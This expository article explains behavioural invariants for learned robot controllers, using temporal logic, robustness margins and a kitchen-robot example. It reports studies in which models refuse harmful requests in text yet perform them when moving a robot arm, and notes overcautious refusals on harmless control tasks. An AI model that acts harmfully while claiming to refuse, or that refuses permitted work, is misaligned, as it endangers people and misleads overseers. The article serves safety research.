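# Behavioural Invariants in Learned Robot Control: Holding Safety Properties Across Environments and Social Manipulation

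## Learned robot controllers and what changes around them

A robot's controller turns sensor readings into actions. In older industrial robots, engineers wrote the controller by hand as explicit rules and equations. A learned controller, which roboticists usually call a policy, is a function trained on data. It maps what the robot senses, and what people tell it, to the next action. Michigan Robotics' *Robot Learning & Foundational Models* describes two common training methods: imitation learning, in which the robot learns from human demonstrations, and reinforcement learning, in which it discovers behaviours by interacting with its environment.

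A learned policy can cope with rooms and requests it was not programmed for, but nobody can work out in detail beforehand what the robot will do in them. This is why researchers are interested in behavioural invariants, which are properties of a robot's behaviour that must hold in every environment within a stated range. "Environment" here means everything outside the policy that affects its inputs or the results of its actions, including people and what they say.

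A kitchen robot with two arms and several cameras might accept spoken requests, fetch knives, fill mugs from a kettle, and carry both past people in the room. It can seriously injure someone without malfunctioning, because a pouring motion that was safe many times before can scald a person whose hand is over the mug.

### The control loop and its three layers

Robot control runs in a loop. The robot senses, computes an action, moves, and senses again, so the new readings include the results of its last movement. If a mug it is reaching for slides two centimetres, the next camera image shows the slide and the next action can correct for it. The robot's errors also affect what it senses next. If it knocks the mug over, it must then act in a scene that may be unlike anything in its training data.

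Current robots usually divide the "compute" step among three layers. In the top layer, a model makes a plan. In the middle layer, a second model turns the plan into low-level commands, and the bottom layer is a conventional controller. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes the upper two layers as common in humanoids.

The planner is a language model or, more often now, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the documentation for one such planner, lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and text as the only output. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), this model observes the room, works out the steps of a task, hands them on for execution and tracks progress until the task is done.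 If someone asks the kitchen robot for tea, its planner might write "fill the blue mug from the kettle".

In many current robots, the movement policy that receives that sentence is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and directly produces robot movements. The model in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) takes text, images and the robot's readings of its own body, and outputs actions as numbers. Some VLAs also write intermediate text. The VLA in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) can break an instruction into segments of a few seconds each, write down a primitive motion such as moving the gripper left, and add that note to its own input before it outputs an action.

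The low-level controller uses the requested movement and the measured state of the joints to drive the motors. Engineers write this layer by conventional means. Google DeepMind recommends that it handle collision-free motion planning, balance and force control, alongside hardware-specific safety mechanisms.

Not every system has this division. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 control a two-armed robot without a separate VLA. On each turn, the models received camera images and commanded gripper positions or joint angles. When the layers are separate, they can disagree. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) uses the term "reasoning-action misalignment" for a robot that produces a plausible plan and then moves in a way that contradicts it. Someone who read only the kitchen robot's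 plan would know that it was going to fill a mug, but not what path the kettle would take.

### Instructions, signs and light as inputs

In symbols, a VLA computes

$$a_t = \pi(I_t, q_t, \ell)$$

where $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $q_t$ for the joint readings, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a_t$ for the action. Anything that alters one of the three inputs can alter the action. A new request changes $\ell$. A lamp changes the pixels in $I_t$, and so does a sign taped to the cupboard, which a model trained on images and text may well be able to read.

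The robot has no separate input channel for facts it should trust. Developers can put standing rules in a system prompt, the text that precedes every request, but these rules are also just input, and training determines how much weight the model gives them. In one physical task, Sun and colleagues gave the robot two containers of household chemicals that produce toxic gas when mixed. Claude Fable 5.1, which controlled the gripper, read both labels in 21 of 22 trials but still attempted the pour in 18 of those 21.

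Harmless rewording of a command can change a robot's action when it should have stayed the same. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which two commands with the same meaning led a robot to behave differently, although language models tolerate such rewording well in text-only use.

For the kitchen robot, the things that can change include:

- the room: a different kitchen, a higher counter, evening light, a wet floor
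- the camera: a knocked mount, steam on the lens, a replacement with other colours
- the objects: an unfamiliar kettle, a glass mug, a knife half under a towel
- the people: where they stand, how fast they move, whether one of them is a small child
- the requests: phrasing, language, a joke, a false claim about what is safe

Developers already test some of these changes. The Gemini Robotics Team's benchmark of 230 tasks varies the background, lighting, textures and distracting objects, and gives instructions with typos, in paraphrase or in another language. It also tests new starting positions and new tasks. The main score measures progress on the task, so a robot could do well on every variation and still carry a knife too close to somebody's face.

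### Why the code does not settle the matter

In a hand-written controller, an engineer can find the line that stops the arm above a certain force and work out when it runs. A neural network's program has no such line. It repeatedly multiplies, adds and applies simple functions, and the same program can run a careful policy or a reckless one, depending on its weights. These are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as a force limit.

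In Google DeepMind's tests of its On-Device 2 model, the success rate rose as the hours of data per task increased, from 6.7% to 53.3% on one robot new to the model and from 24.4% to 75.6% on another. Someone reading only the code could not have told whether to expect the low rates or the high ones.

Training fits the function to a set of examples. The function returns numbers for any image, however far it is from those examples, and the motors run on those numbers without any error message. Google DeepMind lists a limited ability to generalise to tasks outside the training distribution among the model's known limitations. Huang and colleagues note that replacing hard-coded logic with neural inference brings failure modes that classical robotics did not have.

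Developers therefore learn how a controller behaves by testing it. The Gemini Robotics Team ran over 90% of the evaluation episodes for version 1.5 in simulation, but still held that only real-world evaluation could determine the model's quality. Google DeepMind's terms of use reflect some of the remaining doubt. They bar customers from using its robotics models in safety-critical work, such as healthcare and transport.

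### Why cages and fixed limits once sufficed

Earlier industrial robots posed an easier problem because they repeated a programmed motion, usually behind a fence. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, says the safety standards of that period assumed that if engineers can map the path of an arm, they can bound its risk with a cage or a laser tripwire. Engineers can use this method without understanding why the arm moves, but people have to stay outside. *Robotics*, a page by the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, lists a 1984 federal publication on a robot that pinned a worker against a steel safety pole after the worker entered its working range to do maintenance.

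Fixed numerical limits covered the remaining hazards. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the report on the first models in that family, lists the traditional ones as obstacle avoidance, workspace bounds, stable movement and safe contact forces. These limits worked because engineers could foresee most of the hazards. Industry has since relaxed the separation of people and machines, and the rules have changed accordingly. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that the 2025 revision of the US industrial robot standard includes guidance on collaborative robots, which share space with workers.

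A kitchen robot cannot do its job in a cage because it has to hand things to people. Fixed limits on speed and contact force are still useful, but the safe value of each depends on what the robot is holding. A speed that is safe with an empty mug is too fast with a mug of freshly boiled water. A force that a person would not notice from a padded forearm injures them when applied through the tip of a knife. *Gemini Robotics* introduces the term "semantic action safety" for this broader need to respect physical safety constraints in open-ended, unstructured environments.

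### Why chatbot safeguards do not carry over

Makers of language models have put a great deal of work into training them to refuse harmful requests. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, April 2026) argues against relying on robots to inherit this behaviour. "Alignment" here means the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values.

A robot often cannot tell whether a request is dangerous without knowing the setting, because the same request can be harmless in one room and harmful in another. A chatbot, by contrast, can treat some requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, as dangerous whoever sends them. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania account of the paper, gives an example from George Pappas, the paper's senior author: pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring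 it onto a hand is not. Barez, a co-author, adds that the tilt, flow rate and trajectory may be identical in both cases.

Let $h(a, s)$ equal 1 if action $a$ causes harm when the world is in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. In the kettle example, the mug is clear in state $s_1$ and a hand is over it in state $s_2$. The request and the action are the same in both states, but $h(a, s_1) = 0$ and $h(a, s_2) = 1$. A check that uses only the request, or only the movement, must give the same verdict in both states and so be wrong in one of them. A correct decision in both states requires information about $s$.

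The contrast with chatbots is somewhat overdrawn, since the right response to many chatbot questions, such as those about medicine doses, also depends on who is asking and why. A more serious objection is that a model which can see the room has information about $s$, and so might apply its refusal training correctly. Sun and colleagues tested whether models do this. They kept seven models fixed and changed only the means by which each one acted. In four of their five tasks, the request sounded ordinary but the objects on the table made it dangerous.

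| What the model was asked to produce | Share of harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Written instructions for a user | 73% |
| A written plan, as the robot's controller | 84% |
| A program for the simulated robot, without images | 25% |
| Gripper movements in simulation, from camera images | 19% |
| The same, with a list of the objects supplied | 18% |

On the physical robot, six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials when they commanded the gripper. Three of them were also tested controlling the joint angles, and they refused 41% of 252 trials. The last row of the table is the most relevant to the objection. Supplying the names of the objects did not restore refusal, so the models' trouble went beyond recognising the objects. In the task with a pressurised can and a burner, models complied in 174 physical runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them, although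 the same models cite those hazards when asked in text. The study is small, uses one wording per task, and relies on another language model to label the simulated runs, but these weaknesses probably do not explain such a large drop in refusals.

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports one similar case. GPT-6 Astra, controlling a real arm, was asked to carry a cup of water along a path over an exposed memory module. The risk was apparent only from the scene, and the model did not take it into account. One trial is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that the problem can occur outside simulation.

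Such lapses are worse in a robot than in a chatbot because there can be less time to catch them. A person can read a chatbot's bad answer and ignore it. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot's wrong decision can become motion or contact before anyone can correct it.

According to GRASP Lab's summary, Robey and colleagues propose three defences. Developers would write clearer and more explicit rules, sometimes called AI constitutions, into the system prompt. They would place safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, so that one failure is less likely to compromise the whole system. They would also train models on data that includes safety information, so the models learn when an action is dangerous. For the kitchen robot, this might mean a written rule about hot liquids, a check on the kettle's path before the arm moves, and training examples in which a hand appears over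 the mug.

The written rules and the training data both act through the model's own judgement, which is where Sun and colleagues found the failures. Separate checks need not rely on that judgement. Barez, writing in a personal capacity, emphasises the need for safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake.

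Any of these measures can also make the robot less useful. In two case studies of VLMs that generate forceful robot motion, *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) found that safeguards reduced helpful as well as harmful physical contact with people. If the no-entry zone around each person were large enough to prevent any scalding, the kitchen robot could not hand anyone a cup of tea.

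## What a behavioural invariant is

Staying out of the no-entry zone around people is a typical candidate for a behavioural invariant. A robot has this invariant only if it always stays out of the zone, outside the laboratory as well as in it.

### The definition and its quantifiers

Write a run of the robot as a sequence $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, where $s_t$ is the physical state of the robot and its surroundings at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the robot's action. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the covered range, meaning the set of environments for which someone claims the invariant. Let $\varphi$ be a condition that is either true or false at each moment, such as "the kettle is not tipping over anyone's hand". A policy $\pi$ has the invariant $\varphi$ over $\mathcal{E}$ if

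$$\forall e \in \mathcal{E} \;\; \forall \tau \in \mathrm{Runs}(\pi, e) \;\; \forall t \ge 0: \quad \varphi(s_t, a_t)$$

In words, the condition holds at every moment of every run in every covered environment. Dropping any of these quantifiers makes the claim much weaker.

A behavioural invariant must hold at every moment, because a check of only the final state would pass a robot that swung a kettle over a child's head before setting it down safely. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six vision-language models on laboratory and household tasks with a hidden hazard, and counted a simulated run as unsafe if the world entered an unsafe state at any point. A run also counted as unsafe if the model first declined but gave in when the operator insisted.

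An invariant must hold on every run because a model can behave differently in the same environment. The models choose their outputs partly at random, so Alt ran each task ten times per model and setting, with the objects in fixed positions. In one task, the robot had to empty leftovers into a waste beaker, but one leftover was bleach and the beaker held acid. The models acted unsafely in 15 of 360 episodes (4%), and a single unsafe episode is enough to refute the invariant for the model that produced it.

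The phrase "every environment" matters because behaviour can depend heavily on what surrounds the policy, as Alt's knife task shows. The only free surface for the knife was a child's toy box. When the models gave a single answer, they chose the toy box in 4 of 240 episodes. When they issued one command at a time and received feedback after each, they chose it in 69 of 120. Testing only single answers would have badly underestimated how often the models chose the toy box when they received feedback.

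A developer has to state the range of conditions an invariant covers before testing it. Otherwise, the developer could exclude every kitchen in which the robot failed and make the true but useless claim that the invariant holds in the rest.

One bad run refutes an invariant, while no number of good runs proves it, unless they exhaust the possibilities. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formalised this kind of property for computer programs under the name "safety property". If $\sigma$ is a complete run, $\sigma_i$ its first $i$ states and $\beta$ any continuation, then $P$ is a safety property when

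$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \beta: \; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

So if a run breaks the property, it does so by some identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. For example, once scalding water has reached the hand, putting the kettle away carefully does not undo the scald.

### Four meanings of "invariant"

Researchers in different fields use the word "invariant" for different things, and a robot can have one kind without another.

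The definition above describes a stepwise invariant, a condition that is true at every step of a run. For the kitchen robot, $\varphi$ might be "if the gripper holds a knife, the blade points away from the nearest person".

Control engineers more often mean forward invariance, which is a property of a set of states $S$:

$$s_0 \in S \;\Rightarrow\; s_t \in S \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0$$

A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. The set of allowed states may not have this property. Suppose a kettle must stay at least 20 cm from a person who is standing still, and the arm carrying it can slow down by at most 2 m/s every second. At 30 cm from the person and moving towards them at 1 m/s, the kettle is in an allowed state. But it needs $v^2/2b = 25$ cm to stop, where $v$ is its speed and $b$ its braking rate, and it has only 10 cm. So no controller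 can make the set of allowed states forward invariant. A controller can do this for a smaller set, the states in which the distance to the person minus $v^2/2b$ is at least 20 cm.

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) defines a set as "control invariant" if, from every state in it, some available sequence of inputs keeps the system inside. (A barrier function is a formula whose sign shows whether a state is in the set.) A learned policy might still choose inputs that take the system out of the set, so the set is forward invariant only if the policy, or something that corrects it, chooses inputs that keep the system inside.

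Relational invariance means that behaviour stays the same when something that should not matter changes. If $\ell$ and $\ell'$ are two instructions that differ only in an irrelevant way, written $\ell \sim \ell'$, then

$$\ell \sim \ell' \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(I, q, \ell) = \pi(I, q, \ell')$$

where $I$ stands for the camera images and $q$ for the joint readings, as before. The kitchen robot should carry a knife in the same way whether or not the person asking claims to be a chef.

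This condition compares two runs, so no single run can show that a policy violates it. Suppose someone tells the robot that the water is cool, and the robot then pours boiling water over a person's hand. That run breaks a stepwise invariant, but it does not show that the false claim had any influence, because the robot might have poured anyway. Any single run is consistent with a policy that makes the same movements whatever people say, and such a policy is relationally invariant. To detect the influence, testers need a second run with the claim removed and everything else the same.

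Computer scientists met this problem in security. Noninterference requires that the commands of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, point out that noninterference is not a property of individual runs, because whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs the system allows. They call a property "2-safety" if at most two finite runs are enough to refute it. They also prove that an engineer can check such a property as an ordinary safety property of two copies of the system running side by side. Without this construction, standard linear temporal logic, a common language for specifying programs, cannot express noninterference, because it can express only properties of individual runs, as *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) explains.

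Randomness complicates the comparison between runs. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) describes a simple form of noninterference, in which any two runs with the same public inputs must produce the same output, and shows a program that violates it only because it makes random choices. A policy that samples its actions would fail in the same way, even if both runs had identical instructions. To handle this, one can fix the random seed, compare the probabilities of actions over many runs, or compare only the part of the behaviour that matters, such as whether the robot pours.

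Statistical invariance comes from research on cause and effect. It means that the relation between some observed features $X^S$ and an outcome $Y$ is the same in every environment:

$$P^{e}(Y \mid X^S) = P^{f}(Y \mid X^S) \quad \text{for all } e, f \in \mathcal{E}$$

Suppose the full kettle is always red in the robot's training kitchens, but in another household the red kettle is empty. The relation between colour and spilling then reverses, but the relation between weight and spilling may stay the same. Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, give a worked example of such a reversal. A feature correlates positively with a hidden cause of the reward in training and negatively in the test environment, so a policy that learned to rely on the feature becomes harmful. Policies that use only features with a stable relation to the reward avoid this. To identify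 these features, the method has to assume that relations that are stable in the observed environments are also stable in unobserved ones. The setting is also simpler than a robot's, with a single decision per round, and the method is applied to drug dosing.

The kitchen robot can have some of these invariances and lack others:

| Holds | Fails | How this can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | Forward | Every run starts with a slow kettle and keeps its distance, but from a faster start within the allowed states the kettle would come too close |
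| Stepwise | Relational | A polite request gets a slower pour, though no pour ever goes near a hand |
| Relational | Stepwise | The robot pours over the hand however people phrase the request |
| Statistical | Stepwise | At a given tilt and fill level, 2% of pours splash someone, in every kitchen alike |
| Stepwise | Statistical | The robot never splashes anyone, but a given fill level leads to more spills on the counter in some kitchens than in others |

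Statistical invariance is the kind of invariance furthest from a safety guarantee. It can help a policy predict well in a new kitchen, but the relation that stays the same across environments may be a rate of injury.

### Success, stability and average cost

A robot can complete every task and still break a rule on the way. It can also fail at a harmful task and look as if it had refused, which is easier to miss. *HazardArena* (2026) tested a vision-language-action model on a real arm with matched safe and unsafe instructions. After training on safe examples only, the model completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. It failed 54.0% of the safe tasks, so clumsiness alone could prevent harm about that often. Adding examples of refusal to the training cut unsafe completions to 0.4% and left safe completions about the same. This is much better evidence that the model learned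 to tell safe instructions from unsafe ones. *HazardArena* still warns against treating a low rate of unsafe completion alone as evidence of refusal, because the arm may have come close to the harmful result without reaching it.

In control engineering, stability means roughly that a system that starts close enough to a target stays close to it and, in the stronger version, also returns to it. A stable controller can still violate the invariant. It can hold the kettle steadily on a path that runs over somebody's hand, or return to a safe resting position after a bump but swing through a person's space on the way. Conversely, an arm that wanders inside a permitted zone without ever settling satisfies the invariant but is not stable around any point.

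The confusion with average cost is the most important, since much research on safe reinforcement learning uses a limit of this kind. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, gives the standard form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \le d$$

Here $C$ is the cost of a step, $\gamma$ is a factor that can give later costs less weight, and $d$ is the limit. If $C$ is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 1$, then a limit of $d = 0.01$ allows an average of one collision per hundred runs. A kitchen robot that does 20 jobs a day could hit someone every five days on average without exceeding that limit.

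Averaging over runs also means averaging over starting states, so a policy that meets the limit may still be unsafe from some of them, an objection raised in *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021). If one run in a hundred begins with a toddler beside the counter, the robot may collide with the toddler in every one of those runs and still meet the limit. Saengkyongam and colleagues judge a policy by its worst environment, but this does not fully solve the problem because they still average over runs within that environment.

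*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares the two kinds of limit on a very small problem, in which one action adds one unit of damage each time it is chosen and any other choice ends the episode. If expected damage is limited to $c$, the best policy takes the damaging action with probability $c/(1+c)$, which is five times in six when $c = 5$. About one episode in six then has no damage, and about one in seven has more than twice the limit. If a limit of 5 must instead hold with probability one, the best policy incurs exactly 5 units every time.

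*FISAR* (2020) notes that one can rewrite a rule about individual steps as a cumulative cost by giving each step a cost of 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, so that the sum counts violations. A count cannot be negative, so its average is zero only if violations have probability zero. An expected-cost limit of exactly zero therefore amounts to an invariant, apart from events of probability zero, while any positive limit leaves room for violations. *FISAR* also points out that cumulative limits suit cases where some violations are acceptable, which for the kitchen robot might mean wear on the motors or crumbs on the floor.

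One collision refutes the invariant "no collisions", but it does not refute a limit of 0.01 expected collisions per run, because that limit applies to the average over the whole distribution of runs.

### Discouraging a behaviour and ruling it out

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) contrast statistical training objectives with formal invariants. A statistical objective can strongly discourage a behaviour and still leave some probability that it occurs, whereas an invariant states that the system must not reach a given condition "within the modeled system". Drechsler and Plump propose that developers write selected ethical rules as properties a computer can check, and use them both during training and when the system chooses an action.

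Their demonstration is a short C program that compares candidate actions. Each property has a test for violations and a priority. Of two actions, the program ranks higher the one with fewer violations at the highest priority where they differ. Designers can also mark a property as "hard", and the program then rejects any action that violates it if some alternative violates no hard property.

If every available action breaks the hard rule, the program can report the problem but cannot make the rule hold. The same difficulty arises with the fast-moving kettle, where every available action leads too close to the person. A hard rule becomes an invariant only if someone can also show that the robot always has a permitted action left. The word "never" in a specification does not guarantee an invariant either. In the demonstration, for example, "never endanger human life" has the highest priority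 but is not a hard rule.

Drechsler and Plump state that any guarantee depends on the world model, the simplified description of the situation that the checker receives. In the kitchen, steam on a camera might lead the perception system to report that no hand is present. The checker would correctly approve the pour given that input, and the person would still get burned. A proof about a poor model can be worth less than a low accident rate measured in real kitchens. But the proof's assumptions are explicit, so engineers can test them separately.

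The proposal is at an early stage. The program works on facts its designers entered by hand, and it has not been run on a learned robot. Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify the internals of an arbitrary language model with current techniques. They suggest proving properties of the parts around it, such as interfaces and safety-critical decisions.

### Cases that test the definition

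A robot that never moves satisfies "never pour over a hand" in every kitchen because, as Alpern and Schneider explain, a safety property can prohibit things but can never require that something happens. A useful specification for a robot also needs what they call a "liveness property", which requires that something good eventually happens, such as the mug getting filled. They prove that every property of runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

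However, standing still is not always safe. It satisfies rules about the robot's own actions, but a rule about the state of the room can be broken without the robot moving. A motionless arm holding a knife violates "no blade within 30 cm of a person" as soon as a child runs up to it.

Alt included two checks for empty compliance, where a model stays safe only by refusing tasks. The control tasks removed the hazard (for example, a wooden spoon replaced the knife), so the model should have finished the job. Other versions included a safe way to do what the person asked. The safest models showed signs of overcaution on the controls, so part of their good safety record may come from refusing too often.

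A robot that ignores all language can't be persuaded by it, and some current robots come close to this. *LangForce* (2026) trained a policy without instructions that succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a policy with instructions. The scene alone usually showed what the task was. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that changing the instruction barely affected another model, and raised the possibility that the model hardly used language. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a vision-language-action model called π0.5 completed a task in 96.7% of 30 trials when told not to do it.

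Such a robot is relationally invariant to flattery and false claims, but it also ignores "stop". A sensible requirement is therefore that the robot's behaviour stays the same when an irrelevant input changes, and adjusts correctly when a relevant one does. For example, if $\ell^{+}$ asks for the pour and $\ell^{-}$ forbids it, then $\pi(I, q, \ell^{+})$ may start the pour but $\pi(I, q, \ell^{-})$ must not.

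These models can process language. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that a simple classifier could identify the category of the prompt from the models' internal activity with over 99% accuracy, and that the models relied on language more when the scene left the task unclear. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that π0.5 and a second model were fairly insensitive to rephrasing but strongly affected by directional words and empty instructions. Insensitivity to rephrasing is desirable, but a test that only rephrases instructions cannot distinguish a robot that understands them from one that ignores them.

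A robot may also refuse a request in words while carrying it out. Whether it has the invariant depends on what $\varphi$ describes. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same list of objects in text and in simulation, with a request that amounted to stabbing a baby doll. The model refused in every text sample but attempted the stab in every simulated trial in which it controlled the gripper. It therefore satisfied "never agrees in text to stab the doll" but violated "never moves the knife into the doll". In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a policy that controlled an arm refused in 0 of 15 trials, although it named the harm every time it was asked in a separate check.

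Alt's results are more mixed. Averaged over six models, unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the robot simulator, but the whole increase came from the three models with openly available weights, with no measurable rise in the three closed models. Sun and colleagues found a steep drop in refusals among closed models, including two that Alt also tested, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Alt included the information revealing the hazard in the model's input in every setting, while Sun and colleagues often left the model to infer the danger from the objects. Even flagging a hazard did not reliably prevent unsafe actions, since the model had done so before acting in 73% of Alt's unsafe episodes. For physical safety, $\varphi$ should therefore describe movements and their effects, and a separate rule can cover what the robot says.

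The rule "Never tip the kettle while a hand is within a set distance" concerns an action, and the robot can check it before it moves. "Nobody gets scalded" concerns an outcome, which also depends on what other people do next. The robot can follow the first rule and still scald someone who reaches for the mug after the pour has begun. It can also break the first rule without injuring anyone, if the water is lukewarm.

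Alt's simulator scores outcomes. It attaches a label such as "bleach" to each simulated liquid and transfers the label when the robot pours, so it can detect a dangerous mixture even though each pour looks normal. A real robot has no such labels and must predict the result.

Engineers can choose an action rule strict enough to guarantee the outcome under stated assumptions. Suppose the robot needs 0.3 seconds to notice a moving hand and stop the flow, and the last of the water takes another 0.14 seconds to fall 10 cm. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers almost 90 cm in those 0.44 seconds, so the robot may pour only if no hand is within 90 cm of the stream. If the engineers assume hands never move faster than 0.5 m/s, 22 cm is enough, but the invariant then covers only kitchens where nobody suddenly grabs for the mug.

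## Writing an invariant so that it can be checked

The pouring rule could be checked once it specified a distance, a reaction time and an assumed hand speed. "Do not hurt anyone with the knife" describes an outcome, so it also needs measurable quantities before it can be checked.

### From a prohibition to a condition on readings

The developer first needs quantities that the robot can measure or estimate. Let $d$ be the distance in metres from the blade to the nearest part of any person, and $v$ the blade's speed in metres per second. The developer also needs two true-or-false variables, one for whether the gripper holds a knife and one for whether anyone is in the kitchen.

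The next step is to set thresholds. Suppose a person counts as near when $d$ is below 0.5 m, and the blade counts as fast when $v$ is above 0.1 m/s. (These figures are illustrative. A real developer would derive them from injury data and the arm's braking rate.) The rule is then that the blade must not move fast while the robot holds a knife and a person is near. It limits the blade's speed because the robot controls that, but not how close people come.

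The rule still cannot be met at the moment someone steps over the half-metre line while the arm is moving, because the arm cannot slow down instantly. The developer therefore allows it 0.2 seconds. An arm that brakes at 2 m/s² needs all of that time to slow from 0.5 to 0.1 m/s. If it also needs time to detect the person, it has to start braking before they cross the line.

Finally, the developer states the range of conditions the rule covers. This might be home kitchens with ordinary indoor lighting, blades up to 20 cm long, up to four people who move no faster than 1 m/s, and any spoken or written words. People who run are outside this range, which is a serious gap in a house with children, but a buyer can see it. The rule has no term for what people say, so a person who claims to be a chef gets no exception.

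### The rule in two temporal logics

Temporal logic adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, survey its use with learned robot policies. In linear temporal logic (LTL), $\Box$ means "at every step from now on", $\Diamond$ means "at some step, now or later", and $\bigcirc$ means "at the next step". Without the time allowance, the knife rule is

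$$\Box\big((\text{knife} \wedge \text{person} \wedge \text{near}) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{fast}\big)$$

Without the outer brackets, $\Box$ would apply only to the part before the arrow. The formula would then require a slow blade only at the first step, and only in runs where a person is near at every step.

Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room when the room is busy, and visit the break room at least once. Only the conference-room requirement is an invariant, and the other two are liveness properties.

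LTL measures time in steps, not seconds. If the controller takes a reading every 0.2 seconds, the developer can write the allowance as one extra step, replacing $\neg\,\text{fast}$ with $\neg\,\text{fast} \vee \bigcirc\neg\,\text{fast}$. If someone later doubles the controller's rate, the same formula allows only half the time.

Signal temporal logic (STL) avoids this problem. Its basic statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its operators carry time intervals in seconds. Over a 0.8-second stretch in which the robot holds a knife and a person is present, the rule without the allowance is

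$$\Box_{[0,\,0.8]}\big(d \ge 0.5 \;\vee\; v \le 0.1\big)$$

"If near, then slow" has become "not near, or slow", which is logically the same.

### The margin for five readings

An STL formula also has a margin, usually called its robustness, which measures how far a run is from violating the formula or how badly it violates it. The margin of $d \ge 0.5$ is $d - 0.5$. "Or" takes the larger of two margins, and "and" takes the smaller. "Always" takes the smallest margin in its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. A positive margin means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative margin means it does not.

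The knife rule mixes metres with metres per second, so it helps to divide each margin by its threshold first. This changes the size of the result but not its sign:

$$\rho(t) = \max\left(\frac{d(t) - 0.5}{0.5},\; \frac{0.1 - v(t)}{0.1}\right)$$

Suppose a person walks towards the arm while it carries a knife:

| Time (s) | $d$ (m) | $v$ (m/s) | Distance margin | Speed margin | Larger of the two |
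|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.8 | −4.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.4 | −4.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.1 | −2.0 | **−0.1** |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.08 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The smallest value in the last column is −0.1, so the run breaks the rule. At 0.4 seconds the person is 5 cm inside the line and the blade is still moving at three times the permitted speed.

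The version with the allowance gives a different verdict:

$$\Box_{[0,\,0.6]}\big(d \ge 0.5 \;\vee\; \Diamond_{[0,\,0.2]}\, v \le 0.1\big)$$

At 0.4 seconds, the best speed margin within the next 0.2 seconds is 0.2, because the blade has slowed to 0.08 m/s by then. The margins at the first four readings become 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, so the run now satisfies the rule with a margin of 0.2. (The outer interval ends at 0.6 seconds because the formula looks 0.2 seconds ahead.)

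A blade that slowed for an instant five times a second and moved fast in between would satisfy this formula. Replacing the last part with $\Diamond_{[0,0.2]}\Box_{[0,1]}\, v \le 0.1$ rules this out by requiring the blade to stay slow for a full second.

A positive margin at every reading also doesn't show that the margin stayed positive between readings. If the person moves at up to 1 m/s and the blade at up to 0.5 m/s, the distance between them can change by up to 1.5 m every second. Two readings of 0.6 m taken 0.2 s apart therefore do not rule out the distance having fallen to 0.45 m and recovered in between. A careful developer would either read the sensors more often or require a larger margin.

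### Limits, formulas and constitutions

Developers can also write rules as plain numerical limits, or as the sentences of a constitution in the model's prompt.

| Form | Kitchen example | How the robot applies it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | Blade speed at most 0.1 m/s | A program compares one reading with one number | It slows the robot even in an empty room |
| Temporal-logic formula | Slow within 0.2 s when a person is near | A program evaluates the formula on a run or plan | Someone must define and measure every term |
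| Constitution | "Never point a knife at a person" | A model interprets the sentence and the scene | The verdict depends on the model's judgement |

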